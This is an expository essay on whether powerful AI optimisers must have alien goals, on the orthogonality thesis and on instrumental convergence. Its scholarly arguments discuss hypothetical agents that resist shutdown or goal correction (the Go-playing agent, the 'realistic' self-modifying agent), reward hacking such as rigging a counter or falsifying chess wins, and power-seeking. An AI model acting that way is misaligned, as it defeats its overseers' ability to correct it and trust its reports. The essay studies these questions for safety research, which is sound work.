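# Whether a powerful optimiser must have alien goals and alien ways of thinking, and whether powerful optimisers converge on the same subgoals

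## Optimisers, goals and the separate claims at issue

In research on AI safety, an *optimiser* is a system that steers the world towards outcomes that rank high on some ordering, from many different starting conditions. Chess programs, companies and engineers all fit the description to some degree. Writers have long disagreed about what very strong artificial optimisers would be like. Some expect them to have goals and ways of thinking that no human has, and to seek survival, resources and control whatever their goals are. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave two of these ideas their standard form and combined them into a warning about advanced AI. People often accept or reject the ideas as a set, although the arguments for each are different and some are much better than others.

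An AI system might be asked to make a nail factory as productive as possible, measured by nails produced relative to cost, and be allowed to rearrange machines, order steel and change shifts. It is an optimiser if it raises productivity whether the plant starts out well run or chaotic, and recovers when a machine breaks or a supplier fails. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) bases its definition on this robustness. It defines an optimising system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a broad range of starting states, despite disturbances on the way. A ball in a valley meets this definition only weakly, because gravity corrects a nudge but cannot get the ball past a wall. A robot tasked with bringing the ball to the bottom could move it past the wall. Flint applies the definition to the whole system, including both ball and robot, whereas "optimiser"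 usually means only the part that steers.

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions, and its *final goal* is whatever it pursues for its own sake. If the final goal of the factory's AI is productivity, then cheap steel is an *instrumental goal*, or subgoal, which the AI pursues because it helps achieve another goal. The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. The factory's owner, for example, probably cares about productivity only as a means to profit. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. "Order more wire when less than two days' supply remains" would be part of a policy.

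Engineers who train such a system also need a *reward function*, which assigns numbers to states or actions. Training then pushes the system towards behaviour that makes those numbers large. The reward function may fail to capture what the engineers wanted. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was rewarded when it could see few unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. A reward function is also distinct from the trained system's final goal, because it is part of the training set-up, and whether the two match is a question of fact.

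### Measuring optimisation

To call one optimiser stronger than another, one needs a scale. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed the one that most later discussion starts from. Rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best. Find the share of them that are at least as good as the outcome the system achieved. Then take the negative base-2 logarithm of that share, which gives a number of bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates the measure with the comparison process made explicit:

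optimisation power of outcome *x* = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as *x*)

where P is the probability under a stated default process, meaning what would happen without the optimiser.

Suppose the nail line has ten two-way switches, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, each with a different output. If the AI finds the best setting, the result scores 10 bits, because only 1 setting in 1,024 is that good. The eighth-best setting would score 7 bits, because 8 settings in 1,024, or 1 in 128, do at least as well. Each extra bit halves the share of settings that do at least as well, so 20 bits corresponds to about one in a million.

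The figure of 10 bits assumes a default in which every setting is equally likely. The same outcome counts as fewer bits under other defaults. If the default is what a competent engineer would have done, and such an engineer finds the best setting one time in four, the AI's result counts as 2 bits. If the switches were already in the best position and the default is to leave them alone, it counts as 0 bits.

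Yudkowsky recognised the dependence, and used it to explain why people give machines little credit for solutions that look obvious to a human but that a chimpanzee could not find. Others have treated it as a serious defect. *How to measure optimisation power* says nobody has defined "a million random tries", and a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that choosing the default is the entire problem. A taco is much easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, so the score reflects the surroundings as well as the agent. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests fixing a reference agent, perhaps one that does nothing, and scoring other agents against it. This defines how to calculate the score, but somebody still has to choose the reference agent.

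The objection counts against treating bits as an absolute quantity, like mass, but is less of a problem for comparisons. If two systems work on the same ten switches with the same ranking of results, changing the default cannot give the worse result a higher score, because every outcome at least as good as the better result is also at least as good as the worse one. Only the size of the gap can change. Recent formal work makes the starting point explicit. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) represents an agent's power as a number *k* applied to an initial probability distribution over states of the world. At *k* = 0 the distribution is unchanged, and as *k* grows, probability concentrates on states where the agent's value function is high. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) takes a similar approach to policies, with lower "optimization pressure" keeping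 an agent's behaviour closer to a baseline distribution.

The measure has two further limits. First, it leaves out the resources used, so a program that tries all 1,024 settings scores as well as one that works out the answer from a wiring diagram. In the slightly earlier post *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests dividing by the resources used, and describes intelligence as efficient optimisation. Second, the measure uses only the order of outcomes, which is not enough for decisions under risk. Suppose one upgrade is certain to bring good output, and another has a 60% chance of excellent output and a 40% chance of poor output. Ranking excellent above good and good above poor does not settle the choice; the agent needs numbers for how much better each is. An *expected utility maximiser* is an agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale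 of such numbers.

The formula allows any ranking of outcomes. An AI that ranks outcomes by how few nails they yield, and finds the one switch setting that yields the fewest, also scores 10 bits. The measure therefore separates how strongly a system optimises from what it optimises for. But this separation is true by definition, so it does not show that engineers could build a capable machine for every goal.

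### Alien goals and alien thinking

In this debate, "alien" can describe either goals or cognition. *Alien goals* are final goals that no human holds and that human concepts describe badly. *Alien cognition* consists of representations or reasoning that differ from human ones and are hard for people to follow or learn.

An agent with a strange goal can think in ordinary ways. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, imagines visitors from space who credibly offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would know to estimate how many paperclips a given policy would produce and look for policies that produce more. An agent that valued paperclips for their own sake could do the same. Yudkowsky's fable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* describes a species that cares about making heaps of the correct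 size, accepting heaps of 2 or 3 pebbles but rejecting heaps of 9. Its members develop technology, argue over the larger heaps and extrapolate from past trends, much as humans do.

Both goals are easy to state, which makes them less alien than the definition requires. A reader's comment on Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* explains that the paperclips stand in for a goal that need not be so comprehensible, only some distance from what humans prefer. The stand-in is convenient but can mislead, because such a goal would be harder to recognise than the goal of making paperclips.

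The reverse combination, a familiar goal with an alien way of thinking, already exists. People build image classifiers for familiar purposes, such as picking out photographs of cats. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that these programs are vulnerable to adversarial examples, images that cause a classifier to make mistakes a person would not make. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, aimed to win, as every chess player does. Yudkowsky observes in *Optimization* that an opponent could predict Deep Blue's victory far more easily than its moves. Surprising moves are weak evidence of alien cognition, because a grandmaster's moves also surprise a beginner. A better reason to call Deep Blue's play alien is that it searched through far more positions than any person could examine.

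Carlsmith warns against deciding how alien a model is by pointing to unfamiliar circuits inside it, since human behaviour also comes from a tangle of mechanisms. He proposes looking at the overall pattern of behaviour instead. That seems right for judging whether a system is safe to use. It works less well for judging whether a system's thinking is alien, because someone who has to check its reasoning must be able to follow it, even when the conclusions look normal.

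### Four claims

With these terms in place, the popular picture of the powerful optimiser comes apart into four claims:

1. Capability does not fix goals.
2. Strong optimisers, as people actually build them, will have alien goals.
3. They will think in alien ways.
4. They will converge on the same subgoals.

Claim 1 is about possibility. Its best-known version is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom adds in a footnote that this does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent system a particular goal. Arbital likewise presents the thesis as a claim about which designs could exist, not a forecast of which ones people will build.

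Claim 2 is about likelihood, so it needs evidence about how powerful optimisers are actually built. Carlsmith finds it in the first premise of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares: anything like current techniques will produce AIs driven by a complex mix of strange motives that happened to earn high reward in training. Claim 2 does depend on part of claim 1, because no strong optimiser could have alien goals if capability ruled them out. But someone can accept all of claim 1 and deny claim 2. Bostrom mentions that a very capable system might have familiar goals because its designers succeeded in giving it the goals they chose, or because it was a detailed emulation of a human brain and inherited human goals.

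Claim 3 is about how an optimiser works internally. The classifier and the paperclip-maker show that either claim 2 or claim 3 can be true without the other. Bostrom allows for optimisers so unlike humans that nothing in them clearly corresponds to beliefs or desires. Such a system might still work towards a goal that people share.

Claim 4, known as instrumental convergence, is logically independent of claim 2. Agents can share subgoals without having alien goals, as people often do. People who want to raise children, write novels or win elections all find money useful, and Bostrom notes that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent subgoal in modern societies, though hardly anyone has a drive to do it. An AI that wanted only to cure cancer would likewise have a reason to keep running until it had done so. Conversely, an agent could have a thoroughly alien goal that concerned only the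 next half-second. The usual argument that agents will protect themselves would not apply to it, because that argument assumes a goal that extends some way into the future.

Claims 2 and 4 may still be connected in practice, because "converge" can mean several things. The weakest reading is that a subgoal would be useful to most agents. A stronger one is that most agents would pursue it, and a much stronger one is that they would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Scruples like these block the step to the strongest reading. If claim 2 is true and strong optimisers lack anything that works like such scruples, the strongest reading of claim 4 becomes easier to believe.

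### How developers train language models

Claims 2 and 3 depend on how developers build AI systems. Many of the most capable current systems are large language models or are built around them. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers in two main stages.

The first is *pretraining*. The model receives passages from a very large body of mostly human text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. A training algorithm then adjusts the network to make the text that actually came next more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue a legal brief, a recipe or an angry letter. It has not yet been trained to complete tasks, but it already has a policy, because its probabilities for the next word become probabilities of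 action when it writes.

The second stage is *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts the network to make behaviour more likely when it earns reward. Developers usually first train the model on examples of good answers. The model then produces its own answers, or longer sequences of actions such as writing and running a program, and a reward function scores them. The score may come from human raters, another model that imitates raters, or an automatic check, such as whether the program passes its tests.

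Pretraining may make a model's goals and thinking more human-like, while reinforcement learning may make them less so. Carlsmith argues that pretraining gives a model human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on, which makes those concepts more likely to shape its motives. He grants that a system can understand a concept without caring about it. Reinforcement learning is not inherently tied to human writing. When the reward depends only on whether a program passes its tests, a solution that no human would have thought of gets the same reward as a conventional one.

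## Can any level of intelligence go with any final goal?

Bostrom's 2012 statement of the orthogonality thesis begins by describing intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". This means that an agent could have nearly any combination of the two. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His example goals are deliberately bizarre, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

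He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal also has to connect to the way an agent makes decisions, which may take processing power and perhaps some intelligence. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The points about memory and processing power exclude only agents too simple for their goals, so they don't rule out great intelligence with a trivial or harmful goal, which is the combination that worries people.

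The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), says that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that no agent could function with them, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to check. He claims only that a highly intelligent agent can exist with more or less any remaining goal, not that an agent's goals and intelligence can vary freely over time.

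Whether a level of intelligence can go with a final goal also depends on the environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a strong thesis, on which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak one, on which each pairing is possible in some environment. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) challenges the strong thesis with an example. A more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser obeys, and will destroy it and every paperclip within reach if it refuses. On the standard theories of rational choice, the maximiser should give up its goal, because doing so leads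 to more paperclips. This does not show that paperclip maximisers are impossible in other environments.

### Three versions of the thesis

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength:

- **Possibility:** for almost any final goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist.
- **Tractability:** such an agent is no harder to construct than the goal is to compute.
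- **Independence:** among the systems people actually build, a system's intelligence tells you nothing about its final goals.

Arbital defends the tractability version as the strong form of the thesis. No agent could make the number of apples on a table both odd and even, however much it was paid, so the lack of a competent agent with that goal is no objection. But making paperclips is tractable, so this version implies that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as an equally capable agent working for pay. The tractability version would be false if the first agent could keep wanting paperclips only because of a blind spot that also made it a worse thinker.

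Writers often slide from claiming that an agent with any level of intelligence could have any final goal to claiming that intelligence and goals are independent. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses advocates of defending the first, modest claim when challenged and relying on the second, bolder one otherwise. It partly blames the name, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". It also criticises Armstrong for moving from saying that such agents "can exist" to saying that intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals. This criticism is a little harsh, because Armstrong's sentence is still about the goals an agent *could* have.

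The evidence about how readers interpret the thesis is more telling, though limited. In one informal poll, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The essay also gives a published example: a paper on food security cites Bostrom for the claim that an AI's goals are "essentially arbitrary", which he did not argue. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more careful, saying that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal.

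### Arguments for possibility

The oldest argument comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume:

1. Beliefs alone never move anyone to act; a desire is also necessary.
2. Intelligence improves an agent's beliefs and its choice of means.
3. So more intelligence cannot, by itself, give an agent a new final goal.

Philosophers still dispute the first premise. Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if the premise is false. An agent might have desires strong enough to override any beliefs that motivate it, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs.

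Arbital's argument relies less on Hume, requiring only that an agent can answer questions of fact without first deciding what is good. An owner who wants nails and a saboteur who wants to prevent them would get the same answer about which machine layout yields the most nails. Arbital also considers whether this style of argument proves too much. If different causes in a mind could produce any preference, they might also produce a brilliant mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5. In a sense they could, but the false belief would spoil the mind's calculations whenever it tried to build something, while a preference for paperclips does not spoil any calculation about how the world works. This difference supports the thesis better than the enormous size of the space of possible minds, which would equally support the possibility of a brilliant mind with bad arithmetic.

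Armstrong's argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It does not know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every world that a computer program could simulate. It begins by treating worlds with shorter programs as more probable, and revises the probabilities as observations arrive. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. A policy π has an overall score, which one can write as

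score(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

where the sum covers all computable worlds ν, K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν, and V(π, ν) is the total reward that π can expect in ν. No policy scores higher than AIXI's. As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, stress, this is the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. Other agents can still beat it in particular worlds.

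The formula allows rewards for almost anything. Armstrong's key premise is that any measurable goal can be matched with a reward signal. If that premise is true, an ideally intelligent agent exists in theory for every measurable goal.

But AIXI pursues the reward signal, not the goal the signal is meant to represent, so an AIXI rewarded for each nail counted would do just as well by rigging the counter. Arbital concedes that AIXI-tl, a version that a computer could in principle run, can optimise only functions of its own sensory data, so it would be hard to give it the goal of creating diamonds in the outside world. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) narrows the gap between signal and goal by replacing the reward total with a utility function, which assigns a value to each complete history of actions and observations. The paper proves that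 an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function, which roughly means one where events make less and less difference to the value the further in the future they are. But these histories contain only what the agent does and observes, so the result doesn't cover a goal about diamonds that the agent will never observe.

AIXI is also incomputable, so nobody could ever build it. To extend the argument to AIs that could be built, Armstrong imagines giving an AIXI-like agent the task of designing an ordinary AI that serves some goal G. Anyone who claims that no efficient AI could have goal G must say that this designer would fail, despite its unlimited resources, and that a highly motivated human society would fail even with a million years to try. Armstrong admits that these consequences all follow from the original claim and only illustrate how strong it is. They make the claim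 look implausible but aren't separate evidence against it.

Armstrong's argument from oracles goes further, because it describes how to build a superintelligent agent with a chosen goal. An oracle is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose engineers connect one to a machine of roughly human ability that has goal G. The machine queries the oracle about what each available action would lead to, then takes the action that best serves G. Together they form a superintelligent agent with goal G. Armstrong thinks people who could build such human-level machines could build one for almost any goal a human can understand, since human motives already range from those of saints to those of serial killers.

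An oracle's scruples would block the argument only if every possible oracle had them and refused to answer. Some oracles might plausibly refuse, but a critic would need a reason to think that intelligence always brings such scruples.

Armstrong's arguments work best against *convergence*, the claim that every superintelligence people could build would have one of a small set of goals. They are weaker, as he says, against *incompleteness*, the claim that some large categories of goals are out of reach. In comments on Arbital's page, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests that powerful systems of realistic size may be able to keep only certain goals, perhaps those defined directly on their sense data. If so, he would expect human values to be more likely than paperclips to be out of reach, which would be bad news for people trying to build a safe AI.

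*Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a simpler argument. Some minds could work out how to make large numbers of tiny titanium cubes if someone paid them enough. The calculation of which actions produce the most cubes does not depend on the reason for wanting cubes. So another mind could do the same calculation and act directly on the result, making cubes without being paid. Boredom would not stop it either. A person who had to sell cubes to feed a family would keep making them even if the work was dull, unless some other work would also feed the family. The cube-making mind has even less reason to stop, because its actions do not depend on whether it finds the work interesting.

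The argument is convincing if the calculation can be separated from the rest of the mind that performs it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it can be. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence comes with values built in. On this view, a cube-maker without curiosity or fear might never have learned enough to be dangerous.

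Arbital partly answers this objection by arguing that an agent can do research because it understands that research will lead to more cubes, even if it has no interest in research for its own sake. This explains how an already intelligent cube-maker could keep up with a curious rival, but not how it would become intelligent. The objection is therefore stronger as a claim about which minds are likely to arise than as a claim about which minds are possible.

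### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. If it is true, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser might discover that paperclips are not worth pursuing, and stop. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, develops this objection from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains in the usual way, except for those on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, although he knows how much the agony will hurt. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a fully rational person would see that the day of the week is irrelevant, and that a vastly more intelligent being would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

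Häggström points out that the objection needs three assumptions: moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström doubts that all three are true, but accepts that if they were, the standard picture of a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal would be wrong.

The case for the second assumption is that a superintelligence would master other abstract subjects, such as mathematics, so it should master ethics too. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that a moral realist can reject this. He argues that reasoning makes a set of beliefs more coherent, but there may be many coherent sets of moral beliefs, and the true one need not stand out. An agent that starts with the wrong beliefs could therefore reason perfectly and never reach the true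 ones. Bentham's Bulldog answers that reasoning can also reveal new truths. They disagree about the nature of moral knowledge, and neither has settled the question.

The thesis can survive even if Chappell is wrong, because the agent might not act on what it learned. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligent cube-maker could get top marks in a written ethics exam and go on making cubes. Bentham's Bulldog compares such an agent to a brilliant creationist, who is easy to imagine but not what anyone should expect a superb reasoner to be. The comparison is weak because being wrong about evolution leads to false predictions about fossils and bacteria, which gives almost any agent a reason to correct the mistake, while understanding pleasure without caring about it leads to no false predictions. To refute the thesis, a critic would have to show that indifference to morality makes an agent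 worse at reaching its goals, which Bentham's Bulldog does not do.

A realist can still insist that such an agent is not fully rational, and Bostrom allows this. Parfit's hedonist may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning and prediction, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. Bostrom's defence works because this definition is narrow. The thesis is therefore not about wisdom, but the definition is the relevant one for predicting what a powerful machine would do.

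Other defences rely too heavily on definitions. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not realise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal, and switch to it. Häggström answered that an AI that did so could never have had the goal of maximising paperclips, and that its real goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which the realist questions. The constructions from AIXI and oracles are better evidence, because they describe how an agent could be intelligent without ever reconsidering its goal.

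The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), raises an objection that does not depend on a full theory of morality. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but rejects what he calls the practically relevant version of the orthogonality thesis. He proposes instead a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", according to which intelligence and goals can be separated, but separating them completely usually takes effort. He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, by widening their empathy and helping to end slavery. He also points to the Second World War, in which the more moral side attracted more of the best scientists.

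The wartime example is poor evidence because many of those scientists were fleeing Nazi persecution. Armstrong's own list points the other way. It includes the physicist Philipp Lenard, who supported the Nazis, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme, but it isn't a fair sample either.

Aaronson's claim about education is more plausible, but it concerns humans, most of whom already care about other people to some degree. Learning can extend that concern to strangers, but this doesn't show that it would create concern in a mind that had none. Education could therefore improve people even if a very well-educated paperclip maximiser is possible. However, Aaronson is really arguing against the independence version, and his point has some weight there. If intelligence and decent goals tend to go together in humans, the same might be true of machines that learn from humans.

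### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis on one reading but deny that it supports the usual argument about AI risk. They reconstruct that argument as follows:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and humans could not control it if it did.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
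3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They argue that "intelligence" has a different meaning in each premise. In the first, it is *general* intelligence, the kind humans have, only greater. Humans can reflect on their goals and change them, so a system with superhuman general intelligence should be able to do so too. In the second, it is *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. If the two premises are about different things, the conclusion does not follow.

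Müller and Cannon argue that using the instrumental sense of intelligence throughout does not help. The Go program AlphaGo is superhuman at finding good moves, but it threatens nobody because it never considers anything beyond the board. A dangerous successor would have to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why an agent that can think beyond the game in this way could not also question the goal of winning. Those who warn about AI risk seem to assume that such an agent could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", a distinction Müller and Cannon find arbitrary.

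Häggström has a good answer. An agent that compares two goals needs a standard for comparing them, and until it changes its goal, it judges by the one it has. A paperclip maximiser that considers caring about ecosystems instead will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and usually that is keeping its present goal. The Go player can have both of the thoughts that Müller and Cannon mention, but its current goal gives it a reason to prevent anyone from turning it off and no reason to stop caring about Go.

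Häggström is less persuasive when he says the Go player would correctly reject the claim that killing all humans has negative utility. His reason is that "negative utility", for this agent, means fewer wins. But giving the words a new meaning does not make the original claim false. He does better when he supposes the agent accepts a clear moral description, such as that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments. The agent can agree that this is true and still have no reason to care.

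Müller and Cannon anticipate a reply of this kind, in which the AI has moral insight but no moral motivation. They wonder whether an AI without motivation would be dangerous. But an AI could lack moral motivation and still be strongly motivated to win at Go. They add that anyone who makes this reply no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. An agent with great general intelligence whose moral knowledge leaves its goal unchanged, though, is the kind of agent the thesis says is possible.

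Their objection does expose Häggström's assumption that his agent has one explicit goal and judges everything by it. People are not like that, and they sometimes revise what they care about most. An AI built without a single fixed goal might do the same, and it would then matter a great deal which way its goals moved. Critics who call goals and intelligence "oblique" rather than orthogonal build on that possibility, as do those who argue that competition would select for some goals over others.

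### From possible minds to likely ones

The possibility version holds up well against these objections if it keeps Armstrong's exclusions and uses Bostrom's narrow sense of intelligence. Someone who holds all three of the realist's assumptions can still reject it, but must find a flaw in the constructions. The tractability version is less secure. Arbital reports that every design researchers have specified so far leaves the choice of goal open. But as of 2017, the designs that could reason fully about themselves needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Efficient versions might be easier to make for some goals than for others.

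None of this supports the independence version. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes a popular argument for that version from the AI safety educator Robert Miles. He argues that goals compatible with human survival are a tiny part of an enormous space, so we need a specific reason to think we will hit one. This treats building an AI like drawing a goal at random. The nail line with ten switches has 1,024 possible settings, but they aren't necessarily equally likely. Their chances depend on who sets the switches and how. Similarly, we can't infer probabilities from a count of possible goals without describing the process that selects among them.

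The essay suggests several ways that process could favour goals people can live with. Most developers want such goals, and an AI that has them might be no harder to build than one that doesn't. Copying a human brain might be the easiest route to advanced AI. Modelling social behaviour well might also require some real sense of social responsibility. These are only possibilities, and the process could equally favour strange goals. Yudkowsky and Soares think current training methods favour strange goals, but they say explicitly that this claim is separate from the orthogonality thesis.

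Armstrong advises AI designers to put good goals in carefully, because they cannot count on intelligence to supply them. But if nearly any goal can go with great intelligence, a kind one can too, and Arbital uses the thesis to argue that a benevolent superintelligence is possible.

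## Do an agent's goals stay fixed as it learns and changes?

Even if an agent can start with almost any goal, it might lose that goal later by learning new things, rewriting itself or losing out to rivals. The standard view is that a rational agent will try to prevent this. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he can predict that he would kill some people after taking it, and he doesn't want that. He judges the pill by his current goals, not by how satisfied he would be afterwards.

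The general argument is as follows:

1. An agent chooses among its options by how well each one serves its present final goals.
2. What the agent does later affects whether it achieves those goals.
3. A future self with different final goals would usually serve the present ones less well.
4. So the agent usually has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals.

This applies only to final goals. The nail factory's AI would readily stop looking for cheap steel if it learned that cheap steel jams the machines.

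In the conference talk transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explains why the argument matters for agents that can rewrite their own code. A change to the code affects everything the agent does afterwards, whether it improves an algorithm or accidentally alters the agent's goal. Omohundro therefore expects such agents to study themselves closely and write down their goals explicitly before changing anything. Otherwise, a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion might lead an agent that loves books to burn them.

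Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to its own stored goals, so that it can succeed only by changing them. An agent short of memory might delete part of a goal that it never expects to use. And an agent facing an enemy might make itself value revenge even when revenge would harm it, then show the enemy the change as a deterrent. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds cases in which a system bargains over its goals. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one might prefer a partial change of goals to destruction. In all these cases the change serves the goal the agent already has, as it did for Häggström's captured paperclip maximiser. Such changes could be common in a world where AIs can inspect one another's goals and make deals.

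### Which agents protect their goals?

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics. In their model, the agent picks an ordinary action at each step and also picks the utility function it will use next. A utility function gives each moment a value between 0 and 1, and each step into the future counts for less by a factor γ. The paper compares agents that score the future differently:

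hedonistic score = Σ γᵏ × (value of moment *k* by the utility function the agent will have then)

realistic score = Σ γᵏ × (value of moment *k* by the utility function the agent has now)

A third type, the *ignorant* agent, also uses its present utility function but doesn't account for how modifying itself will change its later actions.

In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it set its utility to 1 in every situation by typing a certain command. Suppose γ is 0.9, so the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and honest play earns 0.6 per move, for a total of 6. A hedonistic agent gives the command a score of 10 and types it. A realistic agent predicts that its future self would be content with any move and so play badly. If bad play is worth 0.1 per move by its present standard, the command scores only 1, and the agent leaves the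 bug alone. An ignorant agent is indifferent to the command, so it might type it by accident and ruin its play.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. An agent that plays chess could still tamper with the chessboard program so that it reports false wins. A realistic agent will also resist correction if its designers specified the wrong goal.

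The paper acknowledges that it is nearly tautological to say realistic agents do well by the original utility function, since they are defined as maximising it. The result is useful because it states the conditions for goal preservation: the agent must foresee the effects of changing itself and judge them by its present goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also finds that rationality favours preserving desires, even when the desires are picked at random. More intelligence should bring more foresight, but it is less obvious that every rational agent must judge the future by its present goals.

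### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

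1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. Until it drops a goal, an agent can do everything else that the goal requires.
3. Once it has dropped the goal, means-rationality no longer requires it to take the means to that goal.
4. So at no time does the agent fail to take a required means to a goal it then has.

In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. Nobody offered her cake while she had the goal, so she never failed to act on it. Southan stresses that the claim is only that dropping a goal is not irrational. Keeping a goal is also normally rational, because it usually helps to achieve the goal.

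An obvious objection is that the agent makes its choice before the change, while it still has the goal. One critic, replying online to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, adapts an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She knows this and doesn't press it. The critic argues that she was irrational when she made that choice, because she still wanted a blue wall and chose an option that ruled one out.

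Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure now that it will later lack the means it needs. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent then never fails at a goal it still has. The critic answers that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means to its goal, whether or not it still has the goal when it fails.

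The critic's argument is stronger. If Marian threw away her only brush on the first day, the wall would be just as unpainted as if she had dropped her goal, and everyone would agree that she was irrational. Without the brush she would still want a blue wall on the second day, but her goal was about the wall, not about avoiding disappointment. The exception also seems too broad. It would excuse an agent that knowingly walks off a cliff, because that agent has no goals by the time its project fails, yet staying alive is an obvious means to finishing a long project. People who write wills care about what happens when they will no longer want anything.

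Another commenter, Petr, suspects that the argument works only for short-sighted agents. Suppose a paperclip maker can make ten paperclips in two ways, but one of them will also make it want cakes instead of paperclips. If it counts only the next ten paperclips, it will be indifferent between the two, but if it counts its lifetime total, it will choose the way that keeps its goal. Southan replies that the argument doesn't assume short-sightedness. An agent could foresee that it will no longer have the goal, and consider it irrelevant that it will fail at the goal after that.

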